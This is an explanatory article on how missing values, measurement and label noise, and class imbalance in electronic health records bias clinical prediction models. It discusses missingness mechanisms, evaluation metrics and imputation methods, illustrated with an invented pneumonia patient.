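# Missing values, noise and class imbalance in healthcare data: how they degrade and bias machine-learning models

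## What is wrong with clinical data, and how is a model's performance measured?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will experience an event, such as death in hospital. Developers build it from the data of earlier patients. For each of these patients they need *predictors*, such as age, a blood test result, the pixels of a chest X-ray or the words of a clinical note, and a *label*, which records whether the patient had the disease or experienced the event. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels.

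Much clinical data comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's care. Three features of this data cause trouble for models: some values are missing, some are wrong (noise), and the outcome of interest is often rare (class imbalance). Noise is called measurement error when it affects a predictor and label noise when it affects a label.

Rarity makes errors in the data more harmful, although it is not an error itself, since a flawless record of a healthy population would still contain few deaths. Suppose 100 patients in 10,000 have a disease, and 1% of the healthy ones carry its code by mistake. The model then learns from 199 recorded cases, of which 99, almost half, are healthy people.

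### One patient's row

Mrs Diallo, an invented patient aged 68, arrives at a hospital with pneumonia at 17:30. She has dark skin and speaks little English. The hospital wants a model that estimates, twelve hours after admission, a pneumonia patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To turn her first night into data, the analysts divide it into four-hour windows and average each measurement within each window. Her record becomes one row of a table, with one column for her mean oxygen saturation between 17:30 and 21:30, another for the next four hours, and so on.

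Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, did much the same with the records of 886 children on ventilators in a California intensive care unit. Their table had 99 variables per window, and 18.2% of the data were missing. A blank means only that nobody took the measurement within that window, so the amount of "missing" data depends partly on the window the analysts choose.

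Mrs Diallo's row has blanks too. A nurse skips the usual 02:00 blood sugar check because it would mean waking her and finding an interpreter. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of omission in intensive care. Mrs Diallo's doctor also orders no lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis) because he expects a normal result.

Her oxygen column is complete but wrong. The pulse oximeter on her finger reads 95% when the true figure is 89%, and nothing in the table marks the number as doubtful. El Mir and colleagues note that pulse oximeters are much less accurate on heavily pigmented skin and tend to read too high.

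The label can be wrong. She does develop sepsis during the night and recovers on antibiotics, but at discharge the coder enters pneumonia and leaves sepsis out. The analysts take their labels from the discharge codes, so her row is labelled "no sepsis", and the algorithm learns that a patient like her was safe. A few such rows can matter a good deal. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared raw record data on pneumonia with a gold standard from an earlier study and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the apparent mortality.

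Most of the other rows are correctly labelled "no sepsis", because most patients don't develop it. Clinical datasets are usually imbalanced in this way. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) assembled ten clinical datasets in which the share of positive labels ranged from 35% down to 1.85%. The lowest share was for low readings among 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements in intensive care.

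The analysts split the table into a *training set*, from which the algorithm learns, and a *test set*, which they hold back to see how well the model predicts outcomes for other patients. Digitale and colleagues put the earlier three quarters of their cases in the training set and the later quarter in the test set, and kept each child in only one set. *Deployment* is the model's use on new patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A flaw has different effects at each of these stages. The model learns errors from wrong labels in the training set, whereas wrong labels in the test set distort the measurement of its performance without changing the model. A value missing at deployment has to be handled immediately, without the later measurements that an analyst could look up in an old record.

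### Records made for something else

Only the last problem in Mrs Diallo's row may have been a random typing error. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* that clinicians record data primarily to manage the care of individual patients, so the data may not suit other purposes. According to *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), many scholars trace the limits of these records to their design for billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping. What enters the record therefore depends on what someone decided to measure and which patients reached the clinic.

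How much data a patient's record contains depends in large part on how ill the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and graded their health on the anaesthetists' standard scale. Patients in class 4, who are gravely ill, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. An analyst who keeps only patients with ample data therefore selects sicker patients, and a model trained on them may perform poorly on healthier ones.

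Poor access to care also leaves gaps in the data. People without insurance may never enter the record, at least in American states that did not expand public coverage. El Mir and colleagues call such absences "invisible" missing data, because there is no row in which to notice a blank. They give the example of Indigenous Australians, who are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice. Once patients leave, the rest of their illness goes unrecorded, though those who leave this way have a higher long-term death rate than those who stay.

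### Three mechanisms of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what the probability of a value being missing depends on, a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Here, $R$ denotes the pattern of missing values, $Y_{obs}$ the observed values, and $Y_{mis}$ the true values of the missing entries.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** the chance of a gap depends on no patient data at all, so $P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R)$. A laboratory drops a blood sample.
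- **Missing at random (MAR):** the chance of a gap depends only on values that are present, so $P(R \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(R \mid Y_{obs})$. Doctors order a test less often for older patients, for no other reason than age, and every patient's age is in the record.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the chance of a gap still depends on the unseen values after taking account of everything observed. People with high blood pressure miss appointments because the condition gives them headaches.

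*Missing Data in Clinical Research* (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the laboratory and age examples, and *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) gives the headache example. The names for the types of missing data are unhelpful, since "missing at random" describes gaps that follow a pattern. El Mir and colleagues hold that health data are essentially never missing at random. That is too strong as a universal claim, because samples are sometimes dropped by accident, but it is a safer starting point than its opposite.

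Whether a missing value is MAR or MNAR depends partly on what else the table contains. Mrs Diallo's doctor skipped the lactate test because he expected a normal result. The gap is MAR if he based that expectation on her pulse and blood pressure, and both are in the table. It is MNAR if he based it on how she looked, which nobody wrote down, and his judgement was at least somewhat accurate. Sterne and colleagues accordingly describe MAR as an assumption that justifies an analysis, not a property of the data.

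The assumption that values are missing at random (MAR) cannot be tested on the data alone. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, except that 60 have a lactate result, 30 high and 30 normal, and 40 have none. Under MAR, the 40 untested patients resemble the other 60, so 20 of them would have had high results. But if doctors skipped only patients whose lactate was normal, none of the 40 would have had a high result, and the values are missing not at random (MNAR). The recorded data are the same in both cases.

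Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this always happens. Any model of incomplete data splits into two factors:

$$f(y_{obs}, y_{mis}, r) = f(y_{obs}, r)\; f(y_{mis} \mid y_{obs}, r)$$

The observed data inform only the first factor. The second, the distribution of the unseen values, depends on the modeller's assumptions. One can therefore take any MNAR model, keep its first factor, and replace the second with the distribution found among comparable patients whose values were recorded. The result is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in the distribution they assign to the missing values, which cannot be checked against the observed data.

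Data can provide evidence against MCAR, for instance when older patients clearly have more missing values. To choose between MAR and MNAR, an analyst needs information from outside the dataset, such as knowledge of how the ward works or new measurements from some of the patients whose values are missing. Without such information, the analyst can vary the assumption and check how much the results change. Knowing that a value is missing can also improve a prediction, since the doctor's decision not to test carries information about the patient.

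### Measuring performance

A prediction model produces probabilities, and a ward has to act on them. The *decision threshold* is the predicted risk above which staff flag or treat a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case, the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold is 10%. Choosing it means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each cancer that gets the extensive operation it needs. In a test on 894 women the counts were these:

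| Predicted risk | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (414 of 434, 95%). The remaining 5% is the *false-negative rate*. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag (296 of 460, 64%). *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (414 of 578, 72%). Some studies report a single figure instead. *Accuracy* is the share of all patients classified correctly (79% here), *balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity (80%), and the *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (0.82).

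All of these measures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It measures *discrimination*, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX scored the malignant tumour higher in about 91% of them. The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold. ADNEX had an AUPRC of 0.89, but the AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, so values from different hospitals are hard to compare.

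Ranking is only half of the job. If one divided every ADNEX prediction by 100, Van Calster and colleagues observe, the AUROC would stay the same, and no woman would ever reach the threshold. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Two numbers summarise it, and both come from a regression of the true outcomes on the predictions:

$$\text{log-odds(outcome)} = a + b \times \text{log-odds(predicted risk)}$$

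The *calibration intercept* is $a$ when $b$ is held at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%. The *calibration slope* is $b$ when the regression estimates it. It should be 1, and a lower value means that predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other fault, 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the outcome, as would 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. The slope for ADNEX was 0.93, close to ideal. The model ranked tumours well and spread its predictions about right, but it underestimated the risk.

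The *Brier score* measures both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Interpreting it requires a reference point, such as the score of a model that gives every patient the average risk $p$. That score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of all patients have the outcome and 0.0099 when 1% do.

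*Net benefit* measures whether acting on the model does any good. It is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds of the threshold (1 to 9 at a threshold of 10%). At that threshold, ADNEX scored 0.44, against 0.43 for operating extensively on everybody, a rather small improvement despite its AUROC of 0.91.

### What an average leaves out

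Each of these figures pools all the patients in the test set, which can hide differences between groups. As an invented example, if 400 of the 434 women with cancer belonged to a majority group and 34 to a minority, and each group had ten of the 20 missed cancers, the false-negative rate would be 2.5% in the majority and 29% in the minority. The table of counts would be the same, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Such a difference is called a *subgroup performance gap*, and detecting it requires computing the measures for each group separately.

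Even then, the estimate may be imprecise. With 34 cancers, a sensitivity of 71% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 83%. Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome in a test set, but small groups seldom include that many.

Data flaws can therefore worsen a model's performance overall or for some patients in particular. If blood-pressure cuffs read randomly high or low for everybody, predictions become less accurate for everybody and the pooled AUROC falls. If an oximeter errs on dark skin, the model misses people like Mrs Diallo, but the pooled AUROC may barely change in a hospital where most patients are white. A repair that reduces one of these harms can increase the other.

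The choice of score can also favor one patient group over another. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of only 100 patients each, with outcome rates of 5% and 1%. At each step, they tried random changes to a model and kept the one that raised its overall score most. Selecting changes by AUROC improved ranking in both groups, while selecting them by AUPRC improved ranking in the group with more cases and worsened it in the other. In four real datasets, the same tendency appeared where the groups' outcome rates differed widely, but results were mixed where they did not.

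Separate figures for each group also depend on correct labels. If the test set contains the same coding error as Mrs Diallo's row, a low predicted risk for a patient like her counts as correct, and the measured sensitivity for her group is too high.

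## Why are clinical values missing, and what does a gap tell a model?

Many gaps in a health record depend on how ill the patient is. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* notes that doctors use some laboratory tests for routine screening and order others only when they suspect a specific illness. Mrs Diallo has no lactate result because her doctor expected a normal one, so the gap wrongly suggested that she was healthy. But a blank under "medication" may indicate a serious injury, because an unconscious patient cannot say which drugs he takes. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* gives the example of body weight, which a hospital may measure at a planned admission but not in the emergency department.

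Other gaps arise because patients get care elsewhere. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) reports that a regional healthcare provider's records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the region's rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Presumably, many people had been vaccinated at places like pharmacies or a football stadium, and the provider had not been informed. These gaps are hard to notice because the record looks the same for an unvaccinated patient and for one vaccinated elsewhere.

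Even the gaps created by dividing a record into time windows depend on the patient's condition. Digitale and colleagues observe that staff measure a value more often when it is abnormal or when they expect it to be, so a stable patient tends to have more empty windows.

Statisticians call missingness *informative* when whether a value is present or absent is related to the outcome. This is not the same as MNAR. *Imputation of missing values for electronic health record laboratory data* studied patients with stroke and heart failure in two American health systems. It found that gaps in all the common laboratory values were related to how many other diseases a patient had, and concluded that the values were MNAR. The finding doesn't establish this, because if the record lists those other diseases and they fully explain the gaps, the values are MAR, however informative the gaps may be.

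### What a test order predicts

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much a doctor's decision to order a test reveals. The study covered 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005, and 272 types of laboratory test that doctors ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

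The first analysis ignored the test results and used a regression for each of the 272 types of test to predict survival from the patient's age, sex and race and whether the test was ordered. Ordering the test was statistically significantly associated with survival for 233 of them (86%). For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die than untested ones. The other 22, including cholesterol and prostate tests, were associated with better survival, and doctors at these hospitals typically order such tests at routine check-ups.

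The timing of an order also carried information. White blood cell counts, which rise in many infections, show how much. Three-year survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one, so the result clearly mattered. But a normal result at an unusual time was often no better than an abnormal result at an ordinary time:

| Unusual v ordinary timing | Survival, normal count, unusual timing | Survival, low count, ordinary timing | Survival, high count, ordinary timing |
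|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am v 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday v Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day v at least a year since the previous count | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The hour therefore reflects the doctor's worry, though it doesn't affect the patient's health.

They then compared how well timing and results predicted survival, using the 210 types of test for which enough patients had two consecutive tests. One model used the two results, and another used the hour and weekday of the orders and the interval between them. For 36 types, neither model improved on one that used only age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the results did. For 127 of the 210 types, a model with both timing and results did better than a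 model with either alone.

Much of the advantage came from the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 types of test, against 56 for the result and 47 for the hour. When the analysis used only one test per patient, and therefore had no interval, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 types and the hour for 104. The models were also deliberately simple, with each using only one type of test, so timing could stand in for everything else the doctor knew, including whether the patient was in hospital overnight. Adjusting for the clinical setting explained only part of the hour's effect. A model that already includes diagnoses, drugs and vital signs would probably gain less from timing.

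Still, a model can predict much about a patient's outcome from clinicians' decisions alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. Using demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that use the full record. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* found it feasible to predict feverish patients' prognosis from the list of tests ordered, without any results or vital signs.

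If a model rates a patient as high-risk because a doctor has just ordered tests for sepsis, the prediction may be accurate but add little, since the doctor already suspects sepsis. A high AUROC doesn't show whether a model relies on such orders or detects cases the staff have missed.

### Keeping only complete records

An analyst may respond to gaps by keeping only patients whose records look complete. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber and colleagues, 2017) tested 16 filters, each requiring a certain type of data, such as demographics or laboratory tests. It applied all 65,536 combinations of them to the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. The types of data tended to occur together. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, but 90.9% of those with at least one medication did. Requiring a medication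 therefore also selects for people with a diagnosed illness.

Weber and colleagues also ran the filters on an insurer's claims for 7 million members. An insurer sees the bills from every hospital and clinic it pays, so its data help to show whether a sparse record is incomplete. Most filters selected members who were older and more likely to be female, and they could remove large numbers of people whose data were complete. For example, a healthy 30-year-old man who saw no doctor all year would have a complete but almost empty record.

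Even a mild filter can exclude many patients. Of the 10,000 anaesthesia patients in Rusanov and colleagues' sample, 54.3% had no medication order in the preceding year, so requiring a single order would have excluded them. The Weber Lab's description of a follow-up project, *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records*, reports that the filters in the 2017 study selected sicker patients who seek care more often. Filters can also change a dataset's racial make-up, which Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues later studied in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*. A test set built with the same filter leaves out the same people, so it cannot show how the model performs on them.

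### Two risks for the same patient

If the analyst keeps every patient, the model has to make predictions for patients with missing values. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, show that "the patient's risk" can then mean two things. Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X_o$ is the patient's observed values, and $M$ indicates which values are missing ($R$ in Rubin's definitions).

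$$\text{values-only risk} = \Pr(Y \mid X_o)$$

$$\text{values-and-gaps risk} = \Pr(Y \mid X_o, M)$$

Catoire and colleagues call these the missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional probabilities. The two are equal when knowing which values are missing adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed values, as when a laboratory accidentally drops samples. Otherwise they can differ a lot.

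Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants (blood thinners). Patients with a brain injury often cannot answer the question. Suppose 1,000 people come to hospital after a fall, of whom 100 have a severe brain injury. Anticoagulant users number 200, and 40 of them are among the injured. Of the injured, 60% cannot answer, and of the others 10%, regardless of whether they take the drug. These invented numbers give the following risks:

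| Patient's answer | Patients | Injured | Values-and-gaps risk | Values-only risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes anticoagulants | 160 | 16 | 10% | 20% |
| Does not take them | 690 | 24 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Cannot answer | 150 | 60 | 40% | 10% |

The values-only risk for a user is 20% because 40 of the 200 users have an injury, counting those who could not say they were users. A patient who cannot answer has no recorded value, so their values-only risk is the overall rate of 10%. Taking the missing answer into account raises that risk to 40%. It also lowers the risk for patients who do answer, because being able to talk is a sign of lower risk.

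The hospital can estimate the risk for a given set of observed values and gaps by calculating the proportion of patients with the same values and gaps who had an injury. This works whatever the reason for the gaps, even when data are missing not at random (MNAR), because the hospital knows which values are missing for every patient. As the number of patients grows, the estimates approach the true risks, a property called *consistency*.

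No such count yields the 20%. It depends on how many of the 150 silent patients take anticoagulants, which the record does not show. In the example there are 40, of whom 24 have an injury. But suppose the drug makes bleeding worse and users more likely to lose consciousness, so that 40 of the 60 silent injured patients take it instead of 24. The values are now MNAR. The hospital's records would be exactly the same, as would all three values-and-gaps risks, but the values-only risk for a user would be 26%. In symbols, for a predictor $X$ that is sometimes missing,

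$$\Pr(Y \mid X) = \Pr(Y, M=0 \mid X) + \Pr(Y, M=1 \mid X)$$

and estimating the last term directly would take patients whose value is both missing and known.

The same problem affects a researcher who wants to estimate a parameter, such as the strength of the association between anticoagulants and brain injury. Among the patients who answered, anticoagulant users have 3.1 times the odds of injury of non-users. The true odds ratio is also 3.1 in the first version of the example, but it is 5.9 in the second, and the researcher could not detect the discrepancy from the records. The parameter describes all patients, including those who did not answer, whereas a prediction only has to be right for patients with a given set of recorded and missing values.

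This explains why methods that statisticians distrust can predict well. Discarding every incomplete row generally biases a parameter estimate unless the values are MCAR. For prediction, discarding those rows gives a consistent estimate of the values-and-gaps risk under any mechanism, provided the model has the right form and staff use it only for patients with complete data. In simulations with up to 70% of one predictor missing, Catoire and colleagues found that methods using the pattern of gaps came very close to the lowest achievable error under all five mechanisms tested. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, missed both targets under two of the three mechanisms with informative gaps.

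Catoire and colleagues also used real data to predict severe injury in 678 adults who came to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-energy accidents, of whom 147 (21.7%) were severely injured. The predictors were age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and low blood oxygen, and 37.5% of patients lacked at least one of them. They mention that staff may skip the oxygen measurement when a patient looks well. In Bordeaux, however, the value was missing more often for severely injured patients (32.7%) than for the others (13.7%). These figures mean that 40% of patients without the value had a severe injury, against 18% of patients with it. Among patients with a measurement, the rate was 18% whether or not their oxygen was low, so the value itself gave almost no information about the severity of their injuries.

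Pattern submodels, which fit a separate model for each combination of gaps, had a Brier score of 0.165, against 0.228 for multiple imputation and 0.299 for multiple imputation with missing indicators. Catoire and colleagues interpret the submodels' better score as a sign that the gaps carried information. However, predicting a risk of 21.7% for everyone would have scored 0.170, which is only slightly worse than the submodels' score and within its confidence interval (0.147 to 0.183). A working logistic regression should at least match that constant prediction. The other two methods did much worse, so their scores probably reflect badly fitting models more than the choice of target. The submodels also did worse than multiple imputation in most of the rarer patterns, some of which had only 10 or 15 patients, too few for consistency to help much.

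### When testing habits change

A model that uses gaps in the data relies on the habits that produced them, which change over time. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which clinical practices recorded far more new cases of depression once they had a financial reason to look for it. Hospitals also differ from each other, and Weber and colleagues found that data completeness varied considerably among the seven health systems they studied.

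Using a model may change what doctors measure. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts heart-disease risk in general practice. Doctors often don't measure cholesterol in patients they consider healthy, so the model learns to associate a missing value with low risk. Once doctors hear that cholesterol is an important predictor, they may start measuring it in other patients too, which would change the risk that a missing value indicates.

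Groenwold simulated such changes with 20,000 artificial patients, half of whom lacked the only recorded predictor. Values were missing more often in low-risk patients, partly because of a second risk factor that nobody recorded. A model with a missing indicator reached an AUROC of 0.699 on new patients with the same pattern of missing values. This was higher than the 0.663 of a model trained and tested on complete data, because the missing values carried information about the unrecorded factor. The AUROC of the model with the indicator fell to 0.541, little better than chance, when half of the new patients' values were instead missing purely at random. When no values were missing, its AUROC was 0.663, but it overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average because it had learned that patients with a measurement are at higher risk.

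Multiple imputation looked steadier in this simulation, with an AUROC of 0.663 when the gaps were random. That figure is too good, since it equals the result with no missing values. Groenwold's imputation used the patients' outcomes, including those of the test patients, but the outcome is unknown when a model is in use (*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, 2025).

A missing indicator does not always make a model fragile. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best prediction for a given set of values and gaps stays the same however many values go missing, provided the table marks which values are missing and the gaps depend only on chance or on predictors that are always recorded. Groenwold's model failed because the gaps in its data depended on things the table didn't contain. An indicator is therefore safest under Zhou's conditions, which are also where it is least informative.

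Unmarked gaps, like the missing vaccinations, are more dangerous. If the hospital added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share of patients listed as vaccinated would jump without any change in their health. Zhou and colleagues show that a linear model can do worse than no model after such a change in recording. In a numerical version of their proof, let the outcome be $Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, where $X_2 = -3X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $X_1$ and both noise terms have variance 1. With both predictors recorded, the best model has a mean squared error of 1. If a hospital then stops recording $X_1$ and the table shows 0 for everyone, the old model's error rises to 10, while predicting the average outcome for every patient gives an error of 2. The old model does worse because it still adds $X_2$ to its prediction but no longer adds the $3X_1$ that mostly cancelled it out.

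Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction for linear models that needs no new labels. It compares how often each predictor is nonzero in the old and new data. But it assumes that values go missing completely at random, and people who get vaccinated at a stadium may well differ from those who go to a hospital.

Most of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, knew of no earlier work on how well models transfer when patterns of observation change. They used a natural experiment in intensive care, where staff order tests differently at weekends. They trained models on weekday admissions to predict death from up to 21 laboratory tests in the first 24 hours, then evaluated them on weekend admissions. Models that ignored testing patterns transferred worse than a neural network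 trained to predict the timing and choice of the next tests along with survival, even though analysts often discard this information in the hope of better transfer. The change from weekdays to weekends within one database is fairly mild, so the result may not hold for a move to another country or a new testing policy.

Until there is more evidence of this kind, developers have to judge how stable the gaps will be. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches* advises them to monitor missing-data patterns closely once a model is in use. Groenwold adds that stability depends largely on how the model is presented to doctors. If software flags high-risk patients without displaying its predictors, doctors may go on testing as before. A printed score chart will probably change their testing habits because it shows them which measurements count.

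## How should a prediction model handle missing values?

Most learning algorithms need a number in every cell of the table, so an analyst has to drop the patients with gaps, fill the gaps with estimates (*imputation*), or pick an algorithm that accepts gaps. Statisticians have studied these options for decades, but mostly for estimating parameters. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *missForestPredict* that prediction differs because the method has to work on a single new patient, without the outcome.

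### Nine methods on one small table

In this invented example, a model is trained on six earlier pneumonia patients, including Mrs Diallo, and should predict sepsis in a new patient, Mr Novak. Its predictors are pulse and the latest lactate result. Only one of the methods below uses the earlier lactate result.

| Patient | Pulse | Earlier lactate | Latest lactate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.2 | No sepsis |
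| 2 | 90 | 1.3 | 1.1 | No sepsis |
| 3 | 110 | 2.1 | 2.9 | Sepsis |
| 4 | 120 | 3.1 | 2.8 | Sepsis |
| Mrs Diallo | 100 | – | – | No sepsis (wrong) |
| 6 | – | 2.4 | 3.0 | Sepsis |
| Mr Novak (new) | 114 | 1.6 | – | Unknown |

*Complete-case analysis* drops Mrs Diallo and patient 6 and trains on the other four. The loss grows quickly with the number of predictors. If ten predictors are each missing 5% of their values, independently of one another, only 60% of patients have complete data.

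*Mean filling* gives every patient missing a latest lactate value the average of the five recorded values, 2.2. *Median filling* gives them the middle value, 2.8. *Last observation carried forward* gives Mr Novak his own earlier value, 1.6, but cannot fill in Mrs Diallo's because she never had a lactate test.

*Chained equations* predict each incomplete column in turn from the others. The procedure first fills each gap with the column mean, 2.2 for Mrs Diallo's lactate and 100 for patient 6's pulse. It then fits a regression of lactate on pulse among the patients with a recorded lactate, and replaces Mrs Diallo's missing lactate with the prediction. Next it fits a regression of pulse on lactate among the patients with a recorded pulse, which changes patient 6's pulse from 100 to 116. The new pulse changes the lactate regression, so the cycle repeats until the values stop changing, here at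 a lactate of 2.0 and a pulse of 117. The final lactate equation gives Mr Novak a lactate of 2.7.

Deterministic imputation, or regression imputation, fills each gap with one fixed prediction. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) draws each value at random from the plausible range around the prediction. It repeats this process to make several completed tables, and the differences between them reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. Analysts can train a model on each table and average the predictions.

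*missForest* runs the same cycle but replaces each regression with a random forest, an average of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. The forests can fit curved relationships and interactions that a straight line cannot.

*GAIN*, short for generative adversarial imputation network, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator fills in the missing values, and the discriminator classifies each cell as real or filled in, using a hint that reveals the correct label for some of the cells. Training pushes the generator to make its values harder to tell from real ones, and also penalizes it for failing to reproduce the values that are present.

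The *missing indicator* goes alongside a filled value. It is an extra column with a 1 for Mrs Diallo and Mr Novak, who lack the latest lactate, and a 0 for everyone else. In a logistic regression it lets the model shift the risk of all untested patients up or down:

$$\text{log-odds(sepsis)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{pulse} + \beta_2 \times \text{lactate} + \beta_3 \times \text{lactate missing}$$

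*Pattern submodels* don't require filling in missing values. *Missing data and prediction* (Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, 2018) proposes training a separate submodel for each combination of missing values, using only the patients with that combination. Only Mrs Diallo has the same combination as Mr Novak, and she is wrongly labelled, so his submodel would learn everything from one wrong label. Another option is to train a pulse-only model on all five patients with a recorded pulse, ignoring the lactates that some of them have. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume warn that this second option relies on the strong assumption that values are missing completely at random.

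Gradient-boosted trees offer *native handling* of missing values. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Suppose a tree splits patients at a lactate of 2.0. During training, the algorithm tries sending patients with no lactate result down either branch, or giving them a branch of their own, and keeps the option with the smallest error. Mrs Diallo is labelled "no sepsis", so the algorithm sends patients with no result down the low-lactate branch. Mr Novak's lactate is also missing, so he goes down the same low-risk branch despite his pulse of 114, though a later tree may correct for this.

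| Method | What it assumes | Can it handle Mr Novak alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | Staff will use the model only on patients without gaps | No |
| Mean or median | A typical value is good enough, or the learner can recognise it as a filled one | Yes, with one stored number |
| Last observation carried forward | The value has changed little since the last measurement | Yes, if he has an earlier value |
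| MICE | Gaps are MAR and the regressions have the right form | Only by running another round on the training data |
| missForest | Gaps are MAR and there are enough patients to grow forests | Only if the software stores the forests |
| GAIN | Gaps are MCAR (in its theory) and there are many patients | Yes, with the stored generator |
| Missing indicator | Gaps will mean the same in use as in training | Yes |
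| Pattern submodels | As for the indicator, with enough patients in each pattern | Yes, if his pattern has a submodel |
| Native handling | As for the indicator | Yes |

The choice of software matters as much as the statistical method. The original missForest package cannot fill in missing values for a new patient, so Albu and colleagues wrote missForestPredict, which saves the forests and applies them later in the same order. The common *mice* package has been able to fill in values for new patients since 2020, but Digitale and colleagues found it too slow for live use because it refits the models on every call.

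### Why almost any filling works in the limit

Mean filling looks crude, since it would give Mr Novak the same lactate as a man with a pulse of 70. Yet Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that with enough data it need not cost anything. Let $\Phi$ be a fixed rule for filling gaps, $X_o$ a patient's observed values and $M$ the pattern of gaps. For almost every smooth rule $\Phi$ there is a prediction function $g$ with

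$$g(\Phi(X_o, M)) = E(Y \mid X_o, M)$$

for practically all patients. The right-hand side is the values-and-gaps risk, the best prediction anyone can make from what the record contains. A learner flexible enough to approximate any function will approach it as the number of patients grows. The result holds for all three missingness mechanisms, MNAR included, and for any number of incomplete predictors.

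The proof is geometric. On a chart with pulse on one axis and lactate on the other, patients with both values are scattered, while mean filling places everyone without a lactate on a single line at 2.2. If lactate is continuous, almost no measured patient sits exactly on that line, so the learner can make separate predictions for the patients on it without changing anyone else's. Regression filling puts the same patients on a sloping line, and the same argument applies. The argument fails only for unusual filling rules, such as one that puts patients without a lactate and patients without a pulse on the same line, because the learner then can't tell the two groups apart.

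Laboratories round their results, which the theorem does not allow for. Many patients have a measured lactate of exactly 2.2, for example. A mean used to fill in missing results might be 2.1973 and still differ from every measured value, but a median is usually a value that some patients really have. Adding a missing indicator shows the model which values were measured and which were filled in.

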